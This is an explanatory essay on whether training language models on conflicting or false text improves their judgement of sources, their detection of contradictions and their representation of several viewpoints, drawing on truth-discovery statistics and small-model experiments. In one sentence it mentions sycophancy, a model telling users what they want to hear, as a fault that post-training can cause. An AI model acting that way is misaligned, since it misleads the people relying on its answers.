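# Does Training on Contrasting Viewpoints Help Language Models Spot Inconsistency and Represent Several Perspectives?

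## The claim and how it could be tested

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. It learns to do this from a corpus, a large collection of existing text, much of which usually comes from the public web. Developers have to choose what to keep, because a web crawl holds encyclopedias, court records and scientific papers but also propaganda, rumour, spam and pages that contradict one another. Some writers think a model needs the conflicting and even the false material to tell good sources from bad ones. Others would keep only text that someone has selected for quality.

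Training happens in stages, and the dispute is mostly about the first and largest, pretraining. In this stage, the model receives a stretch of text and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. In symbols, it lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true, so the procedure treats true and false sentences the same way.

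Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Post-training is everything after pretraining that turns the text predictor into an assistant. It includes learning from people's preferences among the model's answers, which can cause faults such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

### The argument for contrast

The strong form of the claim comes from *Gen AI Without Bias?*, an unsigned blog essay of February 2026. It responds to the common suggestion that well-meaning people could build a neutral model by removing bias from its training text. The essay argues that "robust pattern recognition and discernment require contrast". It claims that a model trained without ideological diversity can only parrot the views in its training text, because it lacks the internal "tension" needed to spot inconsistencies, evaluate sources or model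 several perspectives. The essay therefore recommends including everything in the pretraining corpus, such as the Upanishads, *Mein Kampf*, the *Communist Manifesto*, *Atlas Shrugged*, scientific papers, conspiracy forums and propaganda leaflets. It adds that post-training can't make up for a narrow corpus, because it controls behaviour but doesn't provide the underlying knowledge.

The essay supports this claim with an analogy to human readers. "Read and grow" was a slogan of the library movement in the Indian state of Kerala, and nobody added that the books had to be unbiased or government-approved. The writer says that societies that censor what young people read end up with brittle thinkers. The essay cites no experiment on any model, and the analogy is weaker than it looks. A child who picks up a propaganda leaflet often knows what it is, has a teacher or friend to argue with, and can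 check its claims. A model in pretraining is learning to predict the next token, and whether doing this on conflicting text produces anything like critical judgement still needs to be shown.

Stacia Wilson makes a related argument in Free the People's *A Maximally Truth-Seeking AI Must Include Wrong Information*, an opinion piece that takes up a phrase of Elon Musk's. Her example is the cigarette. A language model in the early twentieth century could easily have recommended smoking for stress, with doctors, government and press all behind it. She gives four reasons for putting wrong information into both the training data and the output:

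- People won't reconsider an opinion unless they can see that the system has fairly considered the facts behind it.
- Readers understand their opponents better once they have met the best case for the other side.
- Unorthodox positions, some of which will turn out to be right, get a hearing sooner.
- Nobody can say with certainty which information is wrong, so excluding it hands the decision to a central authority.

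These reasons concern users' trust and who gets to decide what is true. Even if they are all good reasons, a model trained on falsehoods might still be no better at recognising one. Wilson's case does bear on what a model can do, because it implies that a model can present a minority view accurately only if that view appeared in its training data or prompt.

### The case for selection

People on the other side have various worries, one of which is efficiency. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), a paper on small models that write computer code, argues that many code samples teach little because they depend on files the model never receives. It conjectures that training text should be "clear, self-contained, instructive, and balanced", like a good textbook. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), makes a similar complaint about ordinary prose. He thinks the average web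 page is so poor that it is unclear how earlier models learned anything from the internet.

Another worry is accuracy. The survey *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) recommends careful filtering to remove noise and errors so that models learn from reliable information. Musk shares this worry, however Wilson uses his phrase. In June 2025 he announced that his company's model Grok would rewrite all of human knowledge, "adding missing information and deleting errors" (Business Today, 2025). He said Grok would then retrain on the corrected version because there is "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data (Ngo, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok to rewrite human knowledge*, 2025).

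The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) focuses more on accountability. It examines Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that has archived billions of web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away, which has made it one of the most important sources of training text. The foundation wants developers to rely on it less and, in the long term, to use datasets that people create and curate in equitable and transparent ways.

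*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) offers a more modest defence of filtering, arguing that quality filters are useful mainly because they remove bad text at scale. A tiny "golden" set makes a poor pretraining corpus because it lacks diversity. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, however, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) call the need for high-quality text an "apparently common belief" and use their own experiments to argue against it.

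Selecting texts for quality differs from selecting texts that favour one side, though the February essay conflates the two. An editor could pick the best-argued books on both sides of every dispute, and a good history textbook often sets rival accounts on the same page. An unfiltered crawl can be lopsided, with ninety-five pages for one view and five for the other. The essay's warning that a filtered corpus will carry its curators' worldview is reasonable when the curators favour one side. Musk's plan is a fair example, since he asked users to contribute "divisive facts", which Business Today explains as statements that are politically incorrect but in his view true.

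### Three abilities under one word

"Discernment" in the essay covers three abilities: judging sources, spotting inconsistency and representing several viewpoints. They need not come together.

Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its main street to cars, and three models each receive the same four documents: a council traffic count of 12,000 vehicles a day, an anonymous post that puts the figure at 30,000, a shopkeeper's letter against the closure, and a cyclist's letter in favour. The first model reports 12,000 because it gives council records more weight than anonymous posts, but it omits the other figure and presents only the council's view of the closure. The second points out that the two figures can't both be right, but it can't tell which is more reliable and ignores the letters. The third writes one case that the shopkeeper would endorse and another that the cyclist would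 endorse, but it uses 30,000 in the first and 12,000 in the second without noting the discrepancy.

Even the first model may be worse at judging source credibility than it seems. Source credibility is how far one can rely on a source's statements, judging by its record or type, and a habit of siding with officials is at best a rough substitute for it. Potarazu, in an opinion piece, objects that developers increasingly train systems to treat authority as a proxy for truth because authority is easier to measure. If the council had miscounted and the anonymous poster had attached the raw sensor log, a model that had learned only to defer to officials would get the answer wrong.

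Test designers don't always separate these abilities either. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) tests media literacy with invented documents in the styles of encyclopedias, newspapers, forums and fan fiction. In one task, the only relevant document answers the question but is untrustworthy, so the model should abstain. There is no contradiction to notice. Another task, "resolving contradictions", pairs a reliable document with an unreliable one that gives a slightly different number. The model must return the reliable number, and an answer that offers both counts as wrong. Despite its name, this task mostly measures how well a model judges sources, because a model that only flagged the contradiction would fail.

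### Reading a text and learning from it

Each of these abilities could operate at two different moments. In the SMeL Test, one invented encyclopedia entry lists a federal agency's budget as $11 billion, while fan fiction about the same agency lists it as $9.5 billion. When both documents are in the prompt, the model can compare them directly. Researchers call this in-context behaviour because the model's weights don't change.

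During pretraining, the two documents might appear thousands of steps apart. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that models generally train on undifferentiated text with no record of its source, and seldom receive two documents on the same subject together. The second document then conflicts with whatever the model's weights retain from the first. A model that judged sources at this stage would learn more from the encyclopedia than from the story and, if asked months later with no document in front of it, would answer $11 billion. A model internalises a statement when it absorbs it into its weights and afterwards answers as if it were true. A model could discount fan fiction when reading it in a prompt and still internalise its claims when trained on it, so evidence about either case is weak evidence about the other.

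The term "knowledge conflict" covers both a clash between two documents and a clash between a document and what the model has memorised. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives a simple example of the second kind, in which the prompt contains the statement that the capital of France is London, followed by a factual question.

### Four things called contrast

The essay's reading list is a mixture too. At least four kinds of material in it could pass for "contrast":

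- Contradictory answers to one question, such as two budgets for the same agency in the same year. At most one of them is right.
- Opposing opinions. The *Communist Manifesto* and *Atlas Shrugged* disagree about how people ought to live and work, and no fact-checker can settle that.
- Reliable sources beside unreliable ones, say court transcripts beside conspiracy forums. The two may never touch on the same question, in which case they differ in their record without disagreeing about anything.
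- Text that developers usually filter out. A great deal of it has no quarrel with anything. Among the filters that Mohri and colleagues compare, one keeps only English pages, one removes pages with too much repetition, and one demands at least two occurrences of very common words such as "the" and "of". A fluent propaganda tract in English would pass all of them.

Strictly, contrasting material is training text in which sources disagree on the same question, whether about facts or opinions. The contradictory answers and the opposing opinions qualify. Unreliable sources qualify when they address a question that reliable sources also address. Filtered-out text qualifies only if it happens to disagree with another source on the same question.

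Topical variety is different from contrast. A corpus about chess, plumbing and orchids may contain no conflicting statements, while the papers from a single bankruptcy trial may consist mostly of them. Curators already routinely seek topical variety. AI Engineer (2026), a talk on data curation, describes a procedure that uses quality classifiers and topic taxonomies to select and balance material, and removes examples that convey essentially the same information. Removing those examples could reduce contrast, because two pages that differ only in one figure are close to a pure contradiction, yet such a tool may classify them as duplicates. "Balanced" in the textbook paper also refers to coding concepts and skills, as *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* describes it, rather than to points of view.

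### What a fair test would need

A decisive experiment would vary only how much the training documents disagree. The experimenter invents towns, agencies and people, so that no model has prior knowledge of them, and writes several corpora matched in token count, topics, and mix of sources and styles. The documents in one corpus agree on every question, while those in the others disagree on a tenth, a third or half of the questions. The experimenter then trains identical models from scratch, one on each corpus, for the same number of steps, and tests them on people, sources and questions that appear in none of the corpora.

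The test needs new material because a model could learn that one newspaper gets budgets wrong without learning to judge other newspapers. Discernment in the essay's sense should carry over to newspapers the model has never seen. For a similar reason, *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tests finished models with invented sources, to study preferences between types of source without bringing in the biases of real outlets.

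Scoring is difficult because a model that has only become easier to persuade will appear to have better judgment whenever the new document is right. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test design that would detect this. It presents the same question under four conditions: with a verified update, a plausible false update, insufficient evidence, or an explicit instruction to answer according to a counterfactual document. Annotators mark in advance which source should prevail. The tester varies the source's authority separately from the persuasiveness of the writing, and reports both the model's correct changes of answer and its incorrect ones on matched controls.

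A test of inconsistency should mix pairs of documents that contradict each other with pairs that state the same fact in two ways. Otherwise, a model that labels every pair contradictory will get a perfect score. A test of how well a model represents viewpoints needs an outside standard, perhaps a survey of what a population believes or the judgment of people who hold the view.

If the strong claim is right and discernment requires contrast, the model trained on the uniform corpus should fail this test on new material. One clear success would refute the claim. The milder claim that contrast helps predicts only that scores will rise with the share of disagreement in the corpus. Supporters of selection would expect scores to stay flat or fall.

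Most real comparisons depart from this design, and a few confounds (other differences that could explain the result) recur. The most common is the amount of data. The filters in Mohri and colleagues keep between 2.1% and 50.4% of the original pool, so the unfiltered corpus can be nearly fifty times the size of the filtered one. They ask how well a model can possibly do with a given pool, and mainly measure how well it predicts text, so this difference suits their purpose. It would be a serious flaw in a test of the claim about contrast. Repeating the smaller corpus until the training steps match doesn't fully fix the problem, because the number of distinct documents still differs.

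Source labels are another possible confound. Some researchers attach a web address or other marker of origin to each training document, and Ahdritz and Kleiman think this is a promising way to teach source judgement. If a corpus gains labels and contrast together, the labels alone may cause any improvement, so a careful experimenter would train on all four combinations of the two. Topic variety is also a confound, since a conspiracy forum adds new subjects as well as disagreement. And a model that has become a better reader in general will improve on all three abilities, which is a reason to include a control task unrelated to conflicting sources.

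The essay's remark about post-training is worth testing separately. An experimenter could withhold the contrasting material from pretraining and supply it afterwards. If a model pretrained on a uniform corpus caught up after training on a modest amount of this material, the case for pretraining on everything would be much weaker, even if contrast itself proved necessary.

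## Why disagreement between sources could teach reliability, and when it cannot

The February essay does not explain how conflicting text would make a model more discerning. Statisticians have known since the 1970s that, under the right conditions, an analyst can work out how accurate several sources are just by counting how often they agree. Research on language models adds two arguments, one about guessing who wrote a text and another about which errors are easy to memorise. All three suggest ways that contrast could help, but all three can fail when falsehoods are coordinated, as they often are on the web.

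### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate from patient records that contain measurement errors, even when nobody knows the patient's true response. Their procedure starts with a guess at the true answers and uses it to estimate how often each observer errs. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

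Truth discovery, a field that tries to find correct facts in conflicting databases and websites, still uses this idea. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, illustrate it with three sources that list the birthplaces of six politicians. Two of the three list Kenya for Barack Obama, so a majority vote gets his birthplace wrong. But the source that lists Hawaii agrees with the majority on four of the other five politicians, more than either of the other sources does. It therefore gets a higher weight, and the weighted vote gives Hawaii.

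For yes/no questions, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose source i answers correctly with probability pᵢ, whether the right answer is yes or no, and that sources make their mistakes independently. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

aᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ).

Doubling this and subtracting one gives

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = 4pᵢpⱼ − 2pᵢ − 2pⱼ + 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1).

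A source's score, s = 2p − 1, is its accuracy rescaled so that a coin-flipper gets 0, a perfect source gets 1 and a source that is always wrong gets −1. We can count how often two sources agree, so the left-hand side is known and only the scores are unknown. Two sources give one equation with two unknowns, but a third source brings the total to three equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first source is s₁² = (s₁s₂)(s₁s₃) / (s₂s₃). Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) use this method in *Fast and Three-rious* to combine labels from crowd workers and rough automatic rules.

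Suppose three newspapers have answered the same long list of yes/no questions, and nobody has checked their answers. The first and second agree on 74% of the questions, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. On the new scale, these rates become 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Then s₁² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so s₁ = 0.8 and the first paper's accuracy is 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.16 by s₁ gives s₂ = 0.6 and s₃ = 0.2, so the second and third papers' accuracies are 0.8 and 0.6.

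These accuracies can justify siding with a minority. If the first paper says yes and the other two say no, the first favours yes by 0.9/0.1 = 9 to 1, while the other two together favour no by (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6 to 1. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the first paper is right in 60% of such cases.

Disagreement is necessary in this setting. If the three papers never disagreed, every agreement rate would be 1, and the formula would return perfect accuracy for all of them, regardless of what they had printed. A corpus whose sources always agree contains no information about how reliable they are.

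But disagreement is useful only if the sources answer many of the same questions. If the newspapers shared only 100 questions, an agreement rate of 0.56 would have a sampling error of about 0.05. If chance lowered the measured rate to 0.51, the best paper's estimated accuracy would be 1.48, which is impossible. Li and colleagues point out that many sources supply only one or two claims, too few for a good estimate. Most methods also assume that a source is equally reliable on every subject, which is unlikely for a newspaper that prints both sports results and horoscopes.

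### Copies, cartels and the better-than-chance assumption

Suppose that two of the papers have an accuracy of 0.6 and one reprints the other. They always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third paper, whose accuracy is 0.9, on 58% of questions. The rescaled rates are 1, 0.16 and 0.16. For either of the two matching papers, s² = 1 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 1, so the formula gives both an accuracy of 1. The third paper's score is 0.16, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.58. The formula ranks the papers backwards because it treats all agreement as a sign of shared truth. If one bad paper copied only half its answers from the other and worked out the rest independently, the ranking would still be backwards, with the two bad papers at 0.86 and the good one at 0.61.

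Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, detect copying between sources by looking for shared mistakes. When a question has many possible wrong answers, independent sources rarely give the same one. With 100 equally likely wrong answers, two independent sources that are each right 60% of the time will give the same wrong answer only 0.16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 / 100). If two sources keep making the same mistakes, one is probably copying. On a yes/no question, two independent sources with the same accuracy would share a mistake 16% of the time, so shared mistakes are much weaker evidence of copying.

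They tried this on 877 online bookstores that listed authors for 1,263 books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 of the books. A majority vote found the right author list for 71% of the books. Weighting stores by estimated accuracy raised this to 79%, discounting copies raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. A vote among only the ten or so stores that others copied most got 58%, so popularity was a poor guide to accuracy. The repair therefore works on real data, at least for facts as clear-cut as the names on a book cover.

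Detecting copying is also circular, because an analyst needs to know which shared answers are false to find the copiers, but must know which sources copied to tell which answers are false. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) proposes alternating between the two tasks until their results are consistent. Dong and colleagues warn that the search for copies has to begin in the first round. Otherwise a widely copied source can win the first vote, and its copied errors then look like shared truths.

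Sources can coordinate without copying each other word for word. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) studies a "cartel", a group of sources that pushes its own line. When that line is unrelated to the truth, the paper's method ignores the cartel as long as the honest sources' squared scores add up to more than the cartel's. A cartel member's score measures its loyalty to the line, so a small, loyal cartel can outweigh a larger honest group. For example, eighty honest sources with an accuracy of 0.7 have scores of 0.4 each, and their squared scores add up to 12.8. The squared scores of twenty sources that never depart from the line add up to 20, so the method would follow the cartel.

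Even without copying or cartels, agreement rates can't distinguish a world of mostly reliable papers from one in which every answer should be reversed. Changing the sign of every score leaves all the products the same, so newspapers with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 agree exactly as often as those with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Parisi and colleagues resolve this by assuming that most sources are better than chance, and Fu and colleagues by assuming that sources are better than chance on average. The requirement is looser when there are more than two possible answers. Dong and colleagues need a source to give the true answer more often than any particular false one, so with ten equally likely false answers, an accuracy above 1 in 11 is enough.

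The counts provide no evidence for these assumptions, which are wrong on some questions. In Wilson's cigarette example, the authorities would have scored higher because they agreed with one another. The usual remedy is to add some outside knowledge. According to Li and colleagues, even a small set of verified answers improves the results. This is a point in favor of selection, because a conflicting corpus becomes more informative once part of it is known to be sound.

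The method also assumes that each question has a true answer. If the question is whether the council should close the main street to cars, the method gives the highest scores to the sources that best fit the dominant pattern of opinion. Agreement can help in judging sources on matters of fact but not in representing viewpoints.

### Guessing who wrote the text

The analyst in these examples has a table with one column per source. A language model seldom gets source labels, so it would have to recognise the source from the writing itself. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that predicting the next word rewards a model for doing this.

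Andreas's example is an incoherent encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, A, and a third believe another set, B. The rest believe both sets, including the propositions that contradict each other. Each article has a single author and no byline. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles, each ten propositions long. He then fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe identified the type of author 98% of the time from the fifth token of an article. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

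Inferring the author's type helps the network predict what comes next. Assume that A and B are the same size and don't overlap, and that an article opens with five propositions from A. An A-type author always opens this way, an author who believes everything does so one time in 32, and a B-type author never does. The author is therefore A-type with probability 32/33, and the next proposition comes from A with a probability of about 98%. A model that ignored authorship would assign this a probability of 50%. Its average loss on whether the next proposition comes from A or B would be one bit, compared with about 0.11 bits for a model that inferred the author's type.

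Ordinary text offers the same reward. As Andreas notes, a model continuing a sentence that claims rutabagas are sentient needs information about what else such a writer believes, even though the belief is false and rare. This is a good reason to expect contrasting material to help a model represent viewpoints. The network learns what B-type authors write from B-type articles, and if every author were A-type, it would have no author type to infer.

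This does not train the model to favor the truth. The articles, losses and trained weights are the same whether A is true and B false or the reverse. Andreas accepts this in a footnote, saying that when a corpus comes from people with incompatible beliefs, we should not expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any proposition. Without clues about the author, a model that predicts well will produce each camp's propositions in proportion to how often that camp writes. It also doesn't have to resolve a contradiction between two articles, because it can attribute them to different authors. Within one article, a B proposition after five from A would get a low probability, which is at least a crude signal of inconsistency, though the authors who believe everything weaken it.

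Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, bring truth back in through an extra assumption, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. A model that recognises the moon-landing hoax as false can then raise the probability that the same writer will call the Earth flat. In their simplified world, each document makes two statements. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise the answers are random. When there are very many possible answers, knowing which kind of document it is lowers the loss on the second statement by

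H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

That is one bit when half the documents are false, 0.08 bits when 1% are, and zero when none are. Of these theories, this one comes closest to the essay's claim, because the reward for tracking truth rises as the share of false documents approaches half.

It still falls well short of the claim. "Truth" in this model means the answer that appears most often with a given subject, and the false answers are random. If the false documents all gave the same alternative answers, it would be more useful to track which camp wrote each document, as in the encyclopedia. Ravfogel and colleagues also find, in their analysis of a one-layer network, that the internal structure separating true from false can form even when every training sequence is true. Their evidence that falsehoods cluster is suggestive at best. In a set of annotated news articles, pairs of events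 marked as certainly false appeared about twice as often as chance would predict, but an accurate article may report that an event never happened.

### Scattered errors and coherent ones

Predicting text and compressing it are closely related tasks. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p, so a lower training loss means a shorter compressed file. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) uses this link to argue which falsehoods a model can be expected to learn. An idealised learner needs bits to store each rule once. For each document, it needs more bits to record which rule applies and anything the rule doesn't explain.

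The expression 3(2x + 5) expands to 6x + 15. A pupil who always forgets to multiply the second term writes 6x + 5, while a careless pupil might write 6x + 11 and then make an unrelated mistake on the next problem. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 such problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. If every incorrect answer is a random choice from 16 candidates, each takes four bits to record, or 4,000 bits in all, and knowing 999 of the mistakes doesn't help predict the last. If the incorrect answers all follow the forgetful pupil's rule, the learner can store that one short rule and derive every incorrect answer from it. The correct answers compress just as well because they also follow one short rule.

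On this argument, a network should learn the correct rule and largely discard the careless pupil's errors as noise, but it should have no reason to favour the correct rule over the forgetful pupil's. If that holds for ordinary text, a thousand unrelated rumours do less harm than one consistent body of propaganda. Truth discovery has the same weakness when sources copy one another. Li and colleagues explain that assuming sources are independent amounts to saying that true answers coincide and false ones scatter. In training, the same coherent error could arise without copying, if a thousand pupils each misunderstood the lesson in the same way.

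It is doubtful that a learner disbelieves wrong answers just because they are harder to store. Half the answers in the corpus are wrong, so a learner that matches the corpus should give half its probability to wrong answers. Spread over 16 wrong candidates, that is about 3% each. The correct answer, at 50%, is then 16 times as likely as any single wrong answer, even though the learner has no overall preference for correct answers. A fair test has to compare the probability of the correct answer with the combined probability of every possible wrong answer.

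The number of bits needed to encode the errors also depends on whether the learner can predict which wrong rule applies. If each problem gets one of four wrong rules at random, the learner needs two extra bits per problem to record which one. If a visible digit in the problem determines the rule, the learner needs no extra bits. Krestnikov set out to test the compression argument and now keeps it only as the motivation for the experiments, because the results supported only part of it.

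### What experiments should find

These arguments lead to predictions that researchers can check, and some of them go against the essay.

- If reliability comes from agreement, a model trained on overlapping, independent and recognisable sources should later give the answer of the source that others had corroborated elsewhere, even where that source was outnumbered. If the unreliable sources copy one another, the model's preference should shift to them. If nothing in the text identifies the source, only the majority should matter.
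- If models infer authors, a probe should be able to recover the camp behind a document, and a cue in the prompt should be enough to make the model write for either side. Without a cue, its answers should follow the share of each camp in the corpus, whichever is right. A model that has never met one camp's writing should represent it badly.
- If the compression argument holds, the correct answer should gain more than its share of the probability when errors are scattered. Replacing them with the same number of errors that follow one rule should wipe out the gain.

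None of this gives a model a general ability to judge reliability. The agreement method estimates accuracy only for the sources in its table. A model could judge an unfamiliar source only by a feature that the source shares with familiar ones, such as a formal style or an official letterhead. Tests on new sources should therefore find that the model trusts whichever source has the feature, even when the experimenter has given it to the less accurate one.

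## Small models trained from scratch on contradictory answers

Researchers can test these predictions on small models because they can write the whole training corpus themselves and so know which statements in it are false. Anything such a model does with a contradiction must come from that corpus and the training procedure. The experiments are unrealistic, though, because the corpora consist of school mathematics, invented rankings and four-word documents, and the models are far smaller than commercial ones.

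### Scattered errors lose a little ground

Krestnikov ran the most direct test. Krestnikov's compression argument predicts that a network will discard scattered errors and keep coherent ones. A program generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. Every problem appeared in the corpus twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random, so a step that should give 2x + 15 might give 2x + 11. In another, all errors in a given type of problem followed one false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket. Krestnikov trained networks with 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters (adjustable weights) on these corpora, four times each from different random starts, and measured how much probability they gave to each solution.

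Researchers usually compare the correct answer with a single wrong one, which misleads for the reason already given. With five possible errors, a model that simply reproduces the frequencies in its corpus gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.1, so the correct answer wins by five to one without any preference behind it. Krestnikov therefore adds up every wrong answer that the program could have produced:

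share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrongₙ)].

In the example, this share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.1) = 0.5, and stays at 0.5 however many errors are possible. A share above 0.5 means that the model gives the correct answer more weight than its frequency in the corpus. The calculation requires a complete list of possible errors, which exists here only because a program generated the errors. The main corpus has about 12 possible errors per problem.

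At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against random errors was 59.0%. Comparing it only with the one error in the corpus gives 77.6%, and counting how often it beats that error gives 87.4%. These pairwise measures therefore make the advantage over 50% look three to four times as large. A second corpus, made with a different generator, gave 59.4%, so the nine-point advantage is probably real.

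The advantage of correct answers is also fragile. On the main corpus, the three smaller networks gave the correct solution shares of 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1%. These results provide no evidence of an advantage at those sizes, but they don't show a preference for errors either, because small networks assign some probability to answers that never appeared in their training data. When Krestnikov trained the smallest network on a related corpus without errors, it gave the correct solution only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest. On the second corpus, the advantage appears from 12 million parameters upwards.

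The most favourable result for a mixed corpus comes from training on problems with four random errors for each correct solution. A network that matched the training frequencies would give the correct solution a 20% share. The 86-million-parameter networks gave it 36.1%, or 31.4% when Krestnikov counted only problems whose solutions were all the same length. These figures come from two training runs, but they suggest that a network can favour a correct answer beyond its frequency in the training data when random errors outnumber it.

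### Errors that follow a rule

The correct solution had no advantage at any model size over false solutions that followed the main coherent rules. Its share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. It was slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. On problems where the two solutions were equally long, its share ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

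When the errors follow a coherent false rule, the networks prefer whichever rule appears more often in training. The smallest networks preferred the false rule in 72% of pairs when it supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%. The pairwise comparison is fair in this case because each problem has only one possible wrong solution.

Krestnikov found the same thing in ordinary prose. He took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and swapped the names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Networks trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in 45.9% to 48.7% of new pairs, so the original text had no advantage. However, Krestnikov could not control for length as closely as in the mathematics.

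A later experiment tested what happens when a model can predict which error will appear. All the corpora used the same list of possible errors, but the method of choosing from it differed. The choice was random in one corpus, while in another it depended on the last digit of a number visible in the problem, a rule that a network can learn. Krestnikov tested larger networks on problems absent from training and counted only solutions of equal length. The table gives the correct solution's share in percent, where 50 is neutral.

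| Errors in the training corpus | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 99.0 |
| Random | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| One false rule | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| Predictable from one digit | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |

Making the error predictable lowered the share from about 5 points above neutral to 7 below. The share was close to neutral when the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn.

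The data don't settle whether the networks had come to favor the false system. In the 474-million-parameter networks, the correct solution was still more probable than the error that the digit indicated, by about 65 to 35. The correct solution had roughly 43% of the probability, that error had 23%, and the remaining third was spread over other errors on the list. The networks' arithmetic predictions may simply have become less certain. The two corpora also contained different problems, so one may have been better training data for arithmetic than the other.

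Networks sometimes discount a consistent falsehood, which is an exception to the finding about coherent errors. One false rule adds a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and leaves the remaining steps correct. The correct solution's share against this rule was 55.6% in the largest of the original networks and 62.6% in the smallest. There was only one possible error and the solutions were almost equal in length, so neither of the usual distortions explains the result. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for it.

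Cross-checks from other areas of mathematics may help expose a coherent error. In a variant where Krestnikov built them into the problems, the smallest networks preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 47.2% without them. He measured this only pairwise, and the other results shrank under closer scrutiny, so this one needs the same scrutiny.

That scrutiny led Krestnikov to withdraw three claims from the first version of the paper:

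- **The preference for correct answers grows with the complexity of the false system.** Going from one false rule to two had raised pairwise accuracy from 47% to 79%. The correct solution's share barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%.
- **Coherent errors push the correct answer below chance.** This came from the difference in length.
- **The effect exists at every model size.** On the main corpus it appears only at 86 million parameters.

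The paper is a single-author preprint. Krestnikov released the code and the results of each run, so other researchers can repeat the experiments. However, Krestnikov deleted the weights of the networks trained on rented or shared clusters, so other researchers can't examine those networks.

The table's row without errors matters most for the claim about contrast, because it shows that a model in this setting doesn't need to see errors to give them a low probability. Networks that had never seen a wrong solution gave over 96% of the probability to the correct one on new problems. Contradictory training cut this to between 43% and 57%.

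This conclusion has two limits. A network can learn the rules of arithmetic from correct examples alone, but no rule gives a town's traffic count. The share also measures only what a network would write, not whether it could identify which of two conflicting solutions in its prompt is wrong.

### How a network can come to separate true from false

A network might represent a statement as false without becoming any less likely to produce falsehoods. Researchers have found signs of this inside language models. At any point in a text, a model's activations are a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a high-dimensional space. In many models, the activations for true and false statements lie on opposite sides of a boundary in this space. The direction that crosses the boundary is called a "truth direction", and a probe can read it.

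Ravfogel and colleagues used their two-statement documents to build a toy model of how such a direction could arise. Each document has four tokens, a subject and its attribute followed by another such pair, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In the main experiment, 99% of the documents were correct.

Training went through two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, the network had memorised the correct attributes, and it predicted "British" with near certainty even after "France, Rome". After around 7,500 batches, or a million documents, a probe could suddenly distinguish the true documents from the false ones. At about the same time, the network began to assign a lower probability to "British" when the first attribute was wrong.

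The mechanism depends on cancellation. In the simplest version of the network, each token adds one vector to a running total and subtracts the vector for itself. "France" adds its memorised attribute, Paris, and "Paris" adds its matching subject, France, so the contributions of "France, Paris" cancel out. "Rome" adds Italy, so "France, Rome" leaves four vectors: plus Paris, minus France, plus Italy and minus Rome. If each has length 1 and they are all at right angles, their sum has length √4 = 2.

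Layer normalisation, a standard component, turns this difference into a difference in confidence by rescaling every vector to the same length. Suppose the part of the vector that predicts Churchill's nationality has length 1. After a true first statement, the vector contains nothing else, so this part keeps its full length. After a false one, the vector also contains a perpendicular part of length 2, so its total length is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24. Rescaling then shrinks the predictive part to 1/2.24 ≈ 0.45, and the network spreads its probability more evenly over the possible answers.

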